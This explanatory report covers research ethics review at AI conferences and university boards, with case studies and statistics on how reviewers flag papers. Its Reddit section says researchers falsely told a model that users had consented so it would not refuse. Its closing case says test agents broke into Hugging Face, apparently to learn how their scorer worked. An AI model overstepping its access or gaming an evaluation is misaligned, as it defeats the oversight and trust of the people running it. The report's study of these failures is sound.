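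The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs conferences on language research that share a reviewing system called ACL Rolling Review. Authors must fill in a checklist and discuss the limitations and possible social effects of their work in the paper, according to ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Responsible NLP Research checklist*. The ACL's North American conference required the checklist for papers to appear there in 2022, according to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that EMNLP, one of the largest ACL conferences, and the conferences after it would publish the answers with accepted papers. Reviewers who flag a paper for ethics review must give a reason, according to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*.

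The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) specialises in the social effects of computing. Its guidance for reviewers bases ethical judgements on the ACM's general code of ethics and lists discrimination, bias and fairness among the concerns reviewers can flag (ACM FAccT, 2026). The program chairs examine flagged papers, add reviewers if necessary, and decide.

| Conference and date of rules | What authors write | What the rules ask about fairness | Refusal on ethical grounds |
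|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2026 | Compulsory checklist; no separate statement | Consider and inspect for bias; say how representative the data are | Possible in extreme cases; program chairs decide |
| ICML, 2024 | Compulsory impact statement; stock sentence allowed | No specific item in the statement | Reviewers can flag papers for ethics review |
| ACL conferences, 2022–2025 | Compulsory checklist, plus a discussion of limitations and social effects | Covered through dataset limitations and possible effects | Ethics chairs handle flagged papers; NAACL 2022 excluded papers without a checklist |
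| FAccT, 2026 | Authors may include an ethical impacts statement | Reviewers can flag discrimination, bias and fairness issues | Possible; program chairs decide |

None of the provisions in the table requires authors to report results separately for each group. Even FAccT relies on its reviewers to notice a problem, although they are probably more likely to notice one than most reviewers.

Less is clear about two other large conferences, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). NeurIPS (2021) named both among the conferences that had taken steps to set ethical expectations. For its 2023 meeting, ICLR divided ethics cases between an ethics committee and the program chairs. These facts don't establish whether either conference requires authors to disclose anything about fairness. CVPR's rules matter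 particularly here because a paper on classifying faces could easily be submitted there.

The ACL checklist is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist, whose designers had borrowed from ethics questions at an ACL conference. Because conferences have copied one another, authors in much of the field now report on their own conduct through similar checklists, with only light coverage of fairness.

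### Whether program committees should judge ethics

Prunkl and colleagues saw several benefits in the NeurIPS impact statement. Authors understand their methods better than anyone and can spot technical limitations early, which gives regulators more time to respond. A large collection of statements could also show where researchers agree and disagree about risks. Srikumar (2022), in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, adds that the consequences of AI research cannot be completely separated from how researchers conduct it. For example, the face classifier is unfair because of how the team chose its photographs. Reporting an average that hides the gap is poor science as well as an ethical problem, so a program committee can object to it without any special moral authority.

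The case is weaker for harms that depend on what other people do later. Prunkl and colleagues point out that computer scientists are rarely trained to predict these harms, and that even social scientists find it hard. A few hurried sentences might make the task look easy and give readers a false sense of security. Authors also have reasons to play down risks, especially if they work for a company that could face legal claims.

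To get round the lack of expertise, Jessica proposes that authors cite existing criticism of similar technology when they discuss related work, and that reviewers treat an omission like any other missing citation. One reader of the post replied that authors would copy the same few citations from each other, including bad ones. The reader suggested testing whether impact statements work at all by exempting a random half of NeurIPS papers.

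Another reader complained that institutionalised ethics is code for "mandating, banning, censoring" and protects those already in power. Jessica accepted that this was partly a power struggle but doubted that censorship was the aim. We can't tell from blog comments how common this view is among researchers, but Prunkl and colleagues also warned that impact statements could divide researchers along political lines, and that authors would resist decisions that seemed to rest on a reviewer's politics. The complaint is strongest against vague rules, because a committee that can reject "extreme" cases has to decide what is extreme. A fixed duty to report error rates would leave less to reviewers' opinions, though somebody would still have to choose which groups to count, and people will disagree about that too.

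The Computing Research Association, a US body, has published proposals for how conferences should organise ethics review. In *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research*, Cranor, Hazelwood and colleagues (2024) favoured a small, separate committee with members from several disciplines to examine flagged papers, as at NeurIPS. They reasoned that ordinary reviewers may lack the knowledge or time to do this and that area chairs may have too many papers. They acknowledged that ordinary reviewers would fail to flag some papers that needed it, and worried that flags could be abused, since a flag can delay a decision and the person who raises it may have other motives.

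Cranor and colleagues want authors to document approval from a review board where one is available, and they want conferences to publish the number and results of their ethics reviews. They acknowledge that this means more work for volunteers. Their proposals cover eleven areas, including consent, financial conflicts and the use of generative AI, but not fairness between groups, so a conference could follow all of them and still have no fairness protocol.

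Luccioni and colleagues, who chaired the NeurIPS ethics review in 2022, argued against strict rules because laws, regulations and ethical standards differ between countries. They wanted to guide and educate authors without making them follow "rigid ethical protocols" or penalising them for technically important work. For the same reason, they did not require approval from a review board, which researchers in some countries cannot easily get.

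This is a good reason not to insist on review boards, but it doesn't justify failing to ask about error rates. A team in any country can measure its model's error rate for each group if the law lets it record which group each person belongs to, and a rule could exempt teams that can't lawfully do so. NeurIPS already adapts one of its firmest requirements to local law by tying crowd workers' pay to the minimum wage where they work. The ACL conferences instead set their own standard. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* tells ethics reviewers to apply the ACL's code and avoid relying on national laws, because the authors may live in a different country.

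Organisers probably avoided binding rules because they did not want ethics review to work as a barrier. According to *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022), the NeurIPS 2021 program chairs regarded it as "educational, not prohibitive". They would also have found a strict rule hard to apply consistently. After that year's review, NeurIPS reported that it still needed to get its ethics reviewers to agree on what counted as an ethical issue and when authors had dealt with one properly.

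## Six contested studies and the bodies that passed or missed them

Rules for review boards and conferences leave much to the judgment of the people who apply them, so this section looks at what those people did with six studies that caused public controversy between 2014 and 2026. Most of the studies did not go through a machine learning conference, so they are better evidence about review boards and journals than about program committees.

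### Facebook's experiment on moods

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 of its users saw to find out whether moods spread through a social network. Adam Kramer of Facebook designed the experiment with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University. Software marked a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list. One group of users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, another saw fewer negative ones, and two control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly more negative words and about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote. Nobody had asked the users to take part, and the researchers counted their acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as informed consent.

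Cornell's review board decided that the Facebook study did not need its review. According to the university's statement, reprinted in The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014), the board concluded that Hancock was not directly engaged in human research because Facebook had run the experiment independently and he had seen only results, never the users' data. But the published paper lists Hancock and Guillory among the people who designed the research, while Cornell describes their early part as "initial discussions". A board that counted designing an experiment as taking part in it might have claimed jurisdiction. Facebook did not need anyone's permission because it was a company paying for its own research.

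*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* could have refused the paper. The journal required approval from the authors' review board and a statement that participants had consented. The paper's editor, Susan Fiske, had worried about the ethics but understood from the authors that Cornell's board had approved the study as work on existing data. Fiske had chaired a review board for a decade and judged that the journal should not second-guess one, so it deferred to Cornell's board, which had never examined the experiment.

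The paper drew an immediate outcry when it came out in June 2014. The next month, the journal's editor-in-chief published *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). Verma defended the decision to publish and noted that Facebook had no duty to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. The journal did not retract the paper.

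Some bioethicists thought the reaction was worse than the study. A group led by Michelle Meyer warned in *Nature* that the criticism could discourage valuable research and encourage people to think of research as dangerous, according to IU McKinney School of Law. Their concern was reasonable, because Facebook constantly tests changes to its feed, and users would have heard nothing about this one if the company had kept the results to itself. *Emotional Contagion*, part of the social research book *Bit by Bit*, reports a suspicion that companies kept running such experiments but stopped talking about them. The criticism may also have helped persuade Facebook to set up an internal review process.

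### Sexual orientation from photographs

In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that a neural network could often tell gay people from straight people by their faces. They began with 130,741 public photographs from an American dating site and kept 35,326, showing 14,776 people, according to KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication*. They ran these through an existing face recognition network and looked for features that correlated with the orientation people had stated on the site. Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the resulting model picked out the gay man 81 percent of the time, and it was right 71 percent of the time for women. Human judges were right 61 percent of the time for men and 54 percent for women.

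These figures describe a choice between two people, exactly one of whom is gay. Police scanning a crowd would have a harder problem. In *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang give an example with 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, and five photographs of each. Of the 100 men the model rates most likely to be gay, 47 are gay. A random draw of 100 would find only seven gay men, so the model is much better than chance, but it is wrong about the other 53 men it picks, and all 100 would be in danger in a country that punishes homosexuality.

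Stanford's review board approved the study, as the authors stated on the cover page of their draft. The application is not public, so it is hard to know what the approval covered. *The study has been approved by the IRB* (pervade_team, 2017), an essay from a research project on data ethics, offers a likely explanation. The board probably found only that the study posed no added risk to the people in the photographs, who had already shared their faces and orientation on a dating site. The greater danger was to gay people outside the dataset, but under the Common Rule's clause on long-range effects, the board was not supposed to count it.

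A journal owned by the American Psychological Association (APA) had already accepted Wang and Kosinski (2018), *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, when the press took it up in September 2017. Two gay rights groups called the work "junk science", and the journal decided on a further check. According to Inside Higher Ed, the check covered copyright in the photographs and how Stanford's review board had assessed the project. The documents satisfied the APA, and the paper appeared the following year. The journal had confirmed that the board did its job, which did not include judging the question in dispute.

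Wang and Kosinski agreed with their critics that using such a tool on real people would be terrible. They argued that governments and companies were already trying to read intimate traits from faces, and that gay people deserved a warning. They had used only standard software and public pictures, and they did not release their model. The essay on the board's approval replies that gay people did not need data scientists to tell them about surveillance. It also criticises Wang and Kosinski for tying their results to a theory about prenatal hormones that they had not tested and that could make the results more dangerous.

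The warning may have been worth giving. Kosinski and Wang say two other teams have since replicated the result, so suppressing the paper would not have kept the method secret for long. But publishing meant weighing one danger to gay people against another, and no institution was responsible for that judgement, although Kosinski and Wang say more than a dozen experts read the manuscript before formal peer review.

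### Face datasets that outlived their withdrawal

One day in March 2014, researchers at Duke University used eight cameras to film students walking between classes, recording 85 minutes on each. The resulting dataset, DukeMTMC, contained more than two million frames showing about 2,000 people. It became a standard test for person re-identification, in which software tries to recognise the same pedestrian on different cameras. The US Army Research Office and the National Science Foundation funded the study.

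Duke's review board had jurisdiction over this study and set sensible limits. According to The Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students' faces* (2019), the board approved filming in a defined indoor space, with data available only to researchers who asked. The team filmed outdoors and put the data on a public website. Carlo Tomasi, a Duke professor and co-author, took the blame in a statement quoted in Nextgov's *You No Longer Own Your Face* (2019), saying that the board was not at fault because he had failed to consult it at critical points. In a letter to The Duke Chronicle, *Video analysis research at Duke* (2019), he wrote that he had never worked on facial recognition and had wanted to study how objects of any kind move in video.

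The board began to investigate only after press reports in 2019, five years after the filming. Duke took the website down on 25 April of that year. By then companies and military academies had used the data. Megapixels, a project that traces such datasets, found 143 citations from China, almost half of those it could verify. Four Chinese companies that had supplied police with facial recognition software had tested their research on DukeMTMC or on datasets derived from it. The Chronicle links this to the surveillance of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China, though Duke said it could not know how people had used their copies.

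Microsoft withdrew a much larger dataset, MS-Celeb-1M, after the *Financial Times* reported on it in the same investigation. The dataset held more than ten million pictures of about 100,000 people. Microsoft said the site was for academic purposes and the employee who ran it had left, according to Biometric Update's *MS Celeb and other facial biometrics datasets taken down*.

Researchers brought about the withdrawal of Tiny Images, a large collection of very small pictures. Birhane and Prabhu audited it in *Large image datasets* (2020) and found offensive labels. They wanted its makers to remove the offending categories, as the curators of ImageNet planned to do after judging 1,593 of its 2,832 categories of people potentially offensive. The makers of Tiny Images withdrew the whole collection instead, according to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). The audit was possible only because the dataset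 was public. Outsiders cannot inspect a company's private training data in the same way, so the absence of a scandal about a dataset may only mean that outsiders cannot see it.

Both MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images consisted of pictures from the web, and an American review board would probably have found no human subjects in either. A board with jurisdiction would still have struggled to control the copies. At least 135 papers used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal, according to a Princeton University article described in Biometric Update's *Research ethics in machine vision need some attention*. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025) still tests a method on three datasets derived from the Duke footage, and notes that their proposers had abandoned them over privacy. *Person Re-ID in 2025* (2026) includes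 one of the three among its nine test sets.

Researchers have a practical reason to keep using withdrawn datasets, because the easiest way to compare a new method with older ones is to test it on the same pictures. Under the NeurIPS code, authors should stop using these datasets, but the code does not bind other venues, and each new paper that uses the data gives the next team a reason to use it too.

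The scientific case for keeping such data has weakened. Pranav and Lauscher (2026), in *Training on Mass Surveillance Datasets Provides No Empirical Benefits*, tested whether training on re-identification datasets helps software track pedestrians. Networks trained on this data did no better than a general-purpose network on any of three tracking benchmarks, according to a summary by Pranav A, *Questioning the Effectiveness of Person Re-Identification Datasets*. They had learned to rely on clothing colour, and they produced three to five times as many false matches between different people wearing the same colour. Pranav argues that researchers should not build these datasets, because they have no benefit to weigh against the lack of consent. The evidence about tracking is strong, but it may not persuade researchers who mainly want a good score on the re-identification tests themselves.

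### Flawed code for Linux

Security researchers at the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether an attacker could get flaws into Linux, a widely used open-source operating system, by submitting small fixes that looked helpful. They called these "hypocrite commits". Hantke, Dralle, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* that the team deliberately submitted vulnerable changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the system, without the developers' prior consent.

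The team did not seek approval from the university's review board before the experiment. The board later ruled that the study was not research on human subjects. That reading of the Common Rule is defensible, because the team interacted with living people to learn about a procedure for checking code, not about the people themselves. The opposite reading is also defensible, because the experiment tested whether particular developers would notice a trick.

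Review boards are not well placed to judge the study's main risks. The Linux developers lost time and trust, and a flaw that slipped through could have affected people who had never heard of the study. A leading security conference accepted the paper, but the authors withdrew it after a senior Linux developer banned contributions from the university in April 2021. The case was one of several that led security conferences to introduce their own ethics rules.

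### AI persuasion on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. AI models wrote 1,783 comments there without the users' knowledge, according to The Decoder. In one condition, the model received only the post it was answering. In another, it also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which a second model had inferred from the person's earlier posts. In a third, the model had been trained on comments that forum members had credited with changing their views.

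The researchers read the comments before they were posted, to keep out harmful ones. They also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, so it did not need to worry about ethics or privacy, as The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reported. They most likely included this instruction to keep the model from refusing.

The faculty's ethics committee had assessed the plan and identified the main problems. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university described this advice to 404 Media, which reported it in *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, and said it was not legally binding. Ho (2025) reported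 in the *Washington Post* that the university also said researchers themselves are responsible for carrying out and publishing their projects.

Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025) reported that the researchers did not follow the recommendations. They still described the study as approved by the ethics committee. The university also stood by the approval, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Readers who saw the word "approved" would have had little reason to suspect that the committee had asked for changes the researchers never made. A US board reviewing a federally funded version could have made the same three points conditions that the team had to meet before starting.

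The forum's moderators told its members about the experiment in late April 2025. The lead researcher received a formal warning, and the university promised stricter review. Reddit made formal legal demands. The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rules but argued that the importance of understanding AI persuasion justified it. In a later review, the ethics committee judged that the risks had been minimal. The Swiss bioethicist Samia Hurst responded persuasively in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that people who take part in a study are providing a service, and researchers have to tell them about the risks even if those are low. The team decided not to publish its results, but only after the experiment had ended and its subjects had seen the arguments.

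### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on their ability to exploit software flaws broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. No review board, outside funder or program committee appears to have had the power to approve or refuse this evaluation beforehand. It was a company's own research, as Facebook's experiment was, and it had no human subjects. OpenAI could have required approval from a body of its own. Outside investigators came in only afterwards. Their terms let OpenAI set the dates they could examine and redact non-public information, though METR took no payment and stood by its conclusions. METR has also called for companies to log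 such incidents and for independent researchers to investigate or review the most serious, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These measures would help companies learn from an incident but would not give anyone a say before the next test.

### Different gaps and a missing denominator

These failures need different remedies. A wider remit would have let Stanford's board consider gay people outside the dataset, but it would not have helped with DukeMTMC, where the board set good conditions and nobody checked that the team kept to them. Binding powers would have mattered in Zurich, but Cornell's board already had them and concluded that the study was outside its responsibility.

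We cannot estimate from these cases how often the safeguards fail, because a study that a board quietly stops causes no scandal. Suppose boards let six harmful studies through over a decade. If they stopped another six in that time, they failed in half of the cases, but if they stopped 600, they failed in about 1 percent, and the press coverage would be much the same either way. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten says that there is no national database of rejected proposals, that boards reject them in private, and that the commenter knows of no board that even tries to keep count. Harmful studies that nobody noticed are also missing from the record.

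Some harms are also more likely than others to cause a scandal. Covert filming and secret experiments make good news stories, but a model's higher error rate on one group goes unnoticed unless somebody measures it. None of these six controversies was mainly about unequal error rates. If conferences tend to write rules after scandals, as the security conferences did, that may partly explain why they have written so few about fairness.

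| Case | Who examined it, and when | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook's mood experiment | Cornell's board declined to review it; the journal relied on the board | No jurisdiction |
| Sexual orientation from faces | Stanford's board approved it; the journal checked the board's vetting after accepting the paper | Approval within a narrow remit |
| DukeMTMC | Duke's board approved a different plan, then investigated five years after the filming | Discovery only after publication |
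| MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images | Journalists and outside researchers, after release | Discovery only after publication |
| Flawed code for Linux | Minnesota's board, after the experiment, ruled that it had no human subjects | No jurisdiction |
| AI persuasion on Reddit | Zurich's ethics committee advised changes | Advice without force |
| OpenAI's evaluation | Outside investigators, after the attack | No jurisdiction |

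## What conference ethics review flags, and what happens afterwards

Conferences have published fuller records of their ethics decisions than review boards have, starting with NeurIPS's 2020 pilot. The records are incomplete and contradictory in places, but they are enough to work out how reliably reviewers choose papers for ethics review and how rarely that review stops a paper.

### From a ticked box to a decision

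Suppose the team with the face classifier submits its paper to NeurIPS without reporting error rates by group. To flag it, a technical reviewer or the area chair ticks a box on a form and picks the type of concern from a list, in this case discrimination, bias and fairness. In 2021, according to NeurIPS, an algorithm assigned two ethics reviewers with suitable expertise to each flagged paper, and each reviewer had four or five papers to examine.

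The ethics reviewers join the paper's committee and suggest remedies, and the authors can reply. In 2021, serious cases went to the ethics review chairs and program chairs, who could reject the paper or accept it on condition that the authors made certain changes before publication. NeurIPS does not publicly label flagged papers, and it publishes the ethics review of an accepted paper only if the authors choose.

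In 2023, ICLR added a step in which its program chairs went through all 190 flagged papers and decided which ones needed the ethics committee. The committee discussed at least 20 in detail. Under ICLR's guidelines, a paper on a potentially biased model went to the committee only if the model had been deployed or threatened immediate harm. The face classifier would probably have stayed with the program chairs, because no shop had installed it yet. ICLR also gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, and reviewed lower-scoring ones only if they became candidates for acceptance.

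The timetable leaves little time for ethics review. Ethics reviewers cannot start until a technical reviewer has flagged a paper, so in 2021 authors wrote their first response knowing that their paper had been flagged but not what the ethics reviewers thought of it. NeurIPS had not required ethics reviewers to read whole papers, but they often had to, because authors' checklist answers did not show whether they had dealt with a problem. In 2026, NeurIPS allowed emergency ethics reviews until 13 August, three days after the authors' discussion with reviewers was due to end.

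Ethics reviewers may also have to guess what the concern was. ICML's 2026 review form, reproduced in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), makes both the area of concern and the explanation optional. ACL Rolling Review requires a justification, but its organisers complained in 2024 that reviewers left the field empty or typed something like "N/A" in a huge majority of cases. An ethics reviewer who received the face classifier with no explanation would not know whether the concern was the error rates, the consent of the people photographed, or surveillance.

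### The first two years at NeurIPS

In the 2020 pilot, NeurIPS sent a flagged paper to ethics reviewers only if its technical reviews were strong. Thirteen of the 9,467 submissions qualified. The organisers, quoted in the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021), said they rejected four of these papers on ethical grounds and accepted seven conditionally. According to Prunkl and colleagues, the conditions were to revise the impact statement or remove problematic datasets. Ethics review therefore changed the outcome for at least 11 of the 13 papers, but it covered only a few papers that the conference would otherwise probably have accepted.

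NeurIPS widened its ethics review in 2021. It recruited 105 ethics reviewers and gave them every flagged paper, including those likely to be rejected on technical grounds, because the organisers wanted all authors to benefit from the advice. Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, or 2.9 percent.

NeurIPS flagged 34 papers for discrimination, bias or fairness, fewer than 4 in every 1,000 submissions. It flagged more for harmful applications (52), privacy and security (51) and research integrity (47). There was no shortage of experts, since 92 of the 105 ethics reviewers had expertise in discrimination, bias and fairness, nearly three for every paper flagged in that area. For privacy and security, NeurIPS had 34 experts and 51 flagged papers.

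Ethics reviewers commonly found unfairness, among other problems. Some authors had failed to discuss possible biases in a method or dataset, shown few diverse examples, or tested their model on a homogeneous group of people. Many reviewers only asked authors to discuss the problem in the paper. Others asked for changes such as additional experiments, a different dataset, or restrictions on who could obtain the data and code.

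The program chairs accepted eight papers subject to ethical conditions, and all eight eventually appeared at the conference. They rejected one other paper because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final-version deadline. These nine cases amount to 3.4 percent of the flagged papers and about one submission in a thousand. The datasets track had its own review process and joined the system late. Its reviewers flagged ten papers, and the track rejected one partly for ethical reasons.

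NeurIPS accepted 16 percent of flagged papers, compared with 25.6 percent of all submissions, and authors withdrew 29 percent of flagged papers, compared with 20 percent overall. These differences may reflect the papers' quality rather than a hidden penalty for ethical problems. Some reviewers flagged papers because they disliked them, for instance because the results were badly presented, and such papers could easily get low scores too. Authors replied to only 140 of the 452 ethics reviews.

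### Two committees and the same papers

NeurIPS ran an experiment in 2021 that incidentally tested the ethics flags. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the conference duplicated a random tenth of submissions and gave the two copies to separate committees, which did not know about the duplication. The main purpose was to measure how often the committees agreed. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

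Of the 882 duplicated papers still under review when authors saw their first reviews, one set of committees flagged 23 for ethics review and the other flagged 22. Only three papers were in both groups. If each set of committees had picked its papers at random, we would expect an overlap of 23 × 22 / 882, or about 0.6 papers. The actual overlap was about five times that, so the flags were not purely random. Still, 39 of the 42 flagged papers had a flag from only one set of committees.

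The usual way to put a number on such agreement is Cohen's kappa. Simply counting how often the committees agreed would be misleading here, because they agreed on 843 of the 882 papers (95.6 percent), and in 840 of those cases they agreed only in not flagging the paper. Two committees that handed out the same number of flags blindly would have agreed on 95.0 percent. Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement on chance the reviewers actually achieved:

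kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The chance agreement for the flags is the probability that both committees would flag a paper (23/882 × 22/882) plus the probability that neither would (859/882 × 860/882), or 0.9503. The observed agreement is 0.9558, so kappa is (0.9558 − 0.9503) / (1 − 0.9503), or about 0.11.

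The same calculation on the accept and reject decisions gives a kappa of about 0.34, or 0.31 without the 118 withdrawn papers. By this measure, ethics flags were much less consistent than NeurIPS acceptance decisions, which researchers often complain are a lottery.

The kappa of 0.11 is imprecise because it depends on an overlap of three papers. With two more papers in the overlap, it would have been 0.20, and with two fewer, 0.02. But other evidence also suggests that reviewers rarely noticed the same problems. Across the conference, NeurIPS found only eight papers that more than one reviewer had flagged, although nearly every paper had at least three reviewers.

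Ethics reviewers agreed with one another more often once they were reviewing a paper. Two of them reviewed each of 202 papers, and they agreed on about 74 percent. Both found an ethical issue in 39 percent of the papers, and neither found one in about 35 percent.

NeurIPS did not publish the individual answers, so calculating kappa for the two ethics reviewers requires treating them as interchangeable. On average, each found an issue in 52 percent of papers and no issue in 48 percent, so they would have agreed half the time by chance. The resulting kappa is about 0.49, which indicates moderate agreement.

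Ethics reviewers were less consistent in judging whether authors had adequately acknowledged the issue. For 82 percent of papers, at least one ethics reviewer said the authors had not, and in 43 percent of those cases the other reviewer disagreed. If every ethics reviewer answered either yes or no, the pair agreed on about 65 percent of papers, for a kappa of about 0.23. Adding a paragraph on bias may therefore satisfy one ethics reviewer but not another.

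Kappas for flags and for ethics reviewers are not strictly comparable. Kappa tends to be low for rare events, and flags are rare, whereas ethics reviewers reported an issue in about half of their verdicts. The ethics reviewers also took part in the same discussion, so they may have influenced each other. Even so, flagging is fairly clearly the weak point of the system. An expert who examines the face classifier has a reasonable chance of spotting the problem, but whether an expert examines it depends largely on which technical reviewers the paper gets.

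### Papers that nobody flagged

Late in the 2021 process, the program chairs searched the submissions for the names of datasets that their creators had withdrawn, such as MS-Celeb-1M and Tiny Images. They also searched for work on surveillance and on generating faces or voices. Both searches found papers that should have had an ethics review but that no reviewer had flagged. The chairs recommended running such searches systematically, and early enough to be useful. In 2022, Luccioni and colleagues searched for terms such as "facial recognition" and again found papers with clear ethical issues that the reviewers had missed.

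A search works well when papers name the problem, but they often don't mention unequal error rates, because a team that never compared groups has no reason to. A search for "facial recognition" might find the face classifier because of its subject, but it would miss a program for marking school essays that had the same gap between groups. The conference would have to check for missing results, most simply by asking all authors whose models make decisions about people whether they reported results by group.

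Reviewers also flag many papers that need no ethics review. In 2021, this was partly because the form listed plagiarism as an ethical issue, although the program chairs were supposed to deal with it. In 2022, reviewers flagged 115 papers in the main track without naming any area of concern. Luccioni and colleagues had to have all 115 checked by hand, and 103 had no apparent ethical issue. In the datasets track, 50 of 81 flagged papers had none. The ethics chairs classed the issues in the other 31 as minor in two cases, serious in 25, and severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance in four.

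ACL Rolling Review has listed common mistaken reasons that reviewers give for flagging papers. Some reviewers flag a paper because it lacks an ethics section, because people annotated its data, or merely because it is about fairness. The number of fairness flags therefore doesn't measure how many models are unfair. A team that studies bias openly can be flagged for it, while a team with a biased model can avoid a flag by not mentioning the bias, much as measuring unfairness can bring a study before a review board.

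Expert screening can filter out false alarms. At the ACL conference in 2024, ethics chairs looked at the flagged papers before assigning any to ethics reviewers. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), reviewers flagged 391 papers, and the chairs decided that 75 needed a full ethics review. About 20 papers were withdrawn or rejected without review. The ethics committee reached a verdict on 56 papers and found no issue in only one of them, whereas the share with no issue at NeurIPS in 2021 was about a third. This comparison makes ACL's screening look slightly better than it was, because a chair took part in both the screening and the verdict. Screening also cannot catch problems in papers that nobody flagged.

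### The counts since 2022

NeurIPS has published two totals for papers flagged in 2022. Luccioni and colleagues reported 419 in the main track and 81 in the datasets track, or 500 in total. A year later, NeurIPS (2023) gave the 2022 figures as 362 and 112, or 474 in total. Transfers between tracks alone would not explain the difference, since the main track figure fell by 57 and the datasets figure rose by only 31. The main track's flag rate in 2022 was therefore either 4.0 or 3.5 percent, depending on which count is right. Either way, it fell to 3.2 percent in 2023.

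| Area of concern, NeurIPS main track | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Privacy and security | 51 | 63 | 91 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data and algorithms | 22 | 35 | 83 |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 52 | 47 | 76 |
| Research integrity | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Legal compliance | 28 | 17 | 39 |
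| Breach of the code of ethics | – | – | 53 |
| "I don't know" or no area | – | 118 | – |
| Papers flagged | 265 | 362 | 395 |

The 2022 column uses the later figures, and a paper can appear under several areas.

The 2023 ethics chairs announced that reviewers had raised concerns about discrimination, bias and fairness in 33.7 percent of flagged papers, nearly triple the previous year's 13.0 percent. The 33.7 percent figure is wrong because it divides the 122 papers from 2023 by the 2022 total of 362. Dividing by the 2023 total of 395 gives 31 percent.

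The review form had also changed. In 2022, reviewers could flag a paper without naming an area or could tick "I don't know", and 118 papers were flagged in one of these two ways. In 2023, reviewers had to name at least one area. If none of the 118 papers also had a named area, reviewers flagged 47 of the remaining 244 papers for fairness in 2022, or 19 percent. On that basis, the share rose about 1.6-fold in 2023 rather than tripling.

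Reviewers also named more areas per paper in 2023. Fairness made up 13 percent of all the areas they named in 2021, 16 percent in 2022 and 21 percent in 2023. Reviewers probably became more concerned about fairness, but more gradually than the announcement suggests.

NeurIPS received more papers in 2023, and reviewers flagged a smaller proportion of them for ethics review. The chairs concluded that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The following year, according to a NeurIPS fact sheet (2024), reviewers flagged 958 of 17,491 submissions across both tracks, or 5.5 percent, up from 3.8 percent. Researchers are unlikely to have become much less ethical in a year. When two committees rarely flag the same papers, the flag rate probably depends more on the reviewers and their forms than on the research.

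NeurIPS has since published less about its ethics review. The NeurIPS fact sheet (2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers, six times as many as in 2021, but doesn't give the number of flagged papers. NeurIPS's long *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) covers negligent reviewers and the reversal of decisions but not ethics review. NeurIPS has not published the number of conditional acceptances or rejections on ethical grounds in the main track for any year after 2021, so we know that ethics review has grown but not whether it stops or changes more papers.

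There is even less information about other conferences. CSPaper's *ICLR 2025 Townhall* (2025), a forum post about a public meeting at ICLR, reports that the legality of data was the largest category of ethical concern that year, with 38 cases. If this second-hand account is right, ICLR's reviewers raised concerns about the legality of data more often than about fairness.

### What authors do after a rejection

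Conferences have the most influence over authors when they make acceptance conditional on changes. In 2021, NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight papers and eventually accepted all of them. That year NAACL, the ACL's North American conference, conditionally accepted seven papers, mostly asking authors to clarify how they had treated human subjects, whether a review board had been involved, and whether they had respected websites' terms of service. It eventually accepted six and rejected one, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*.

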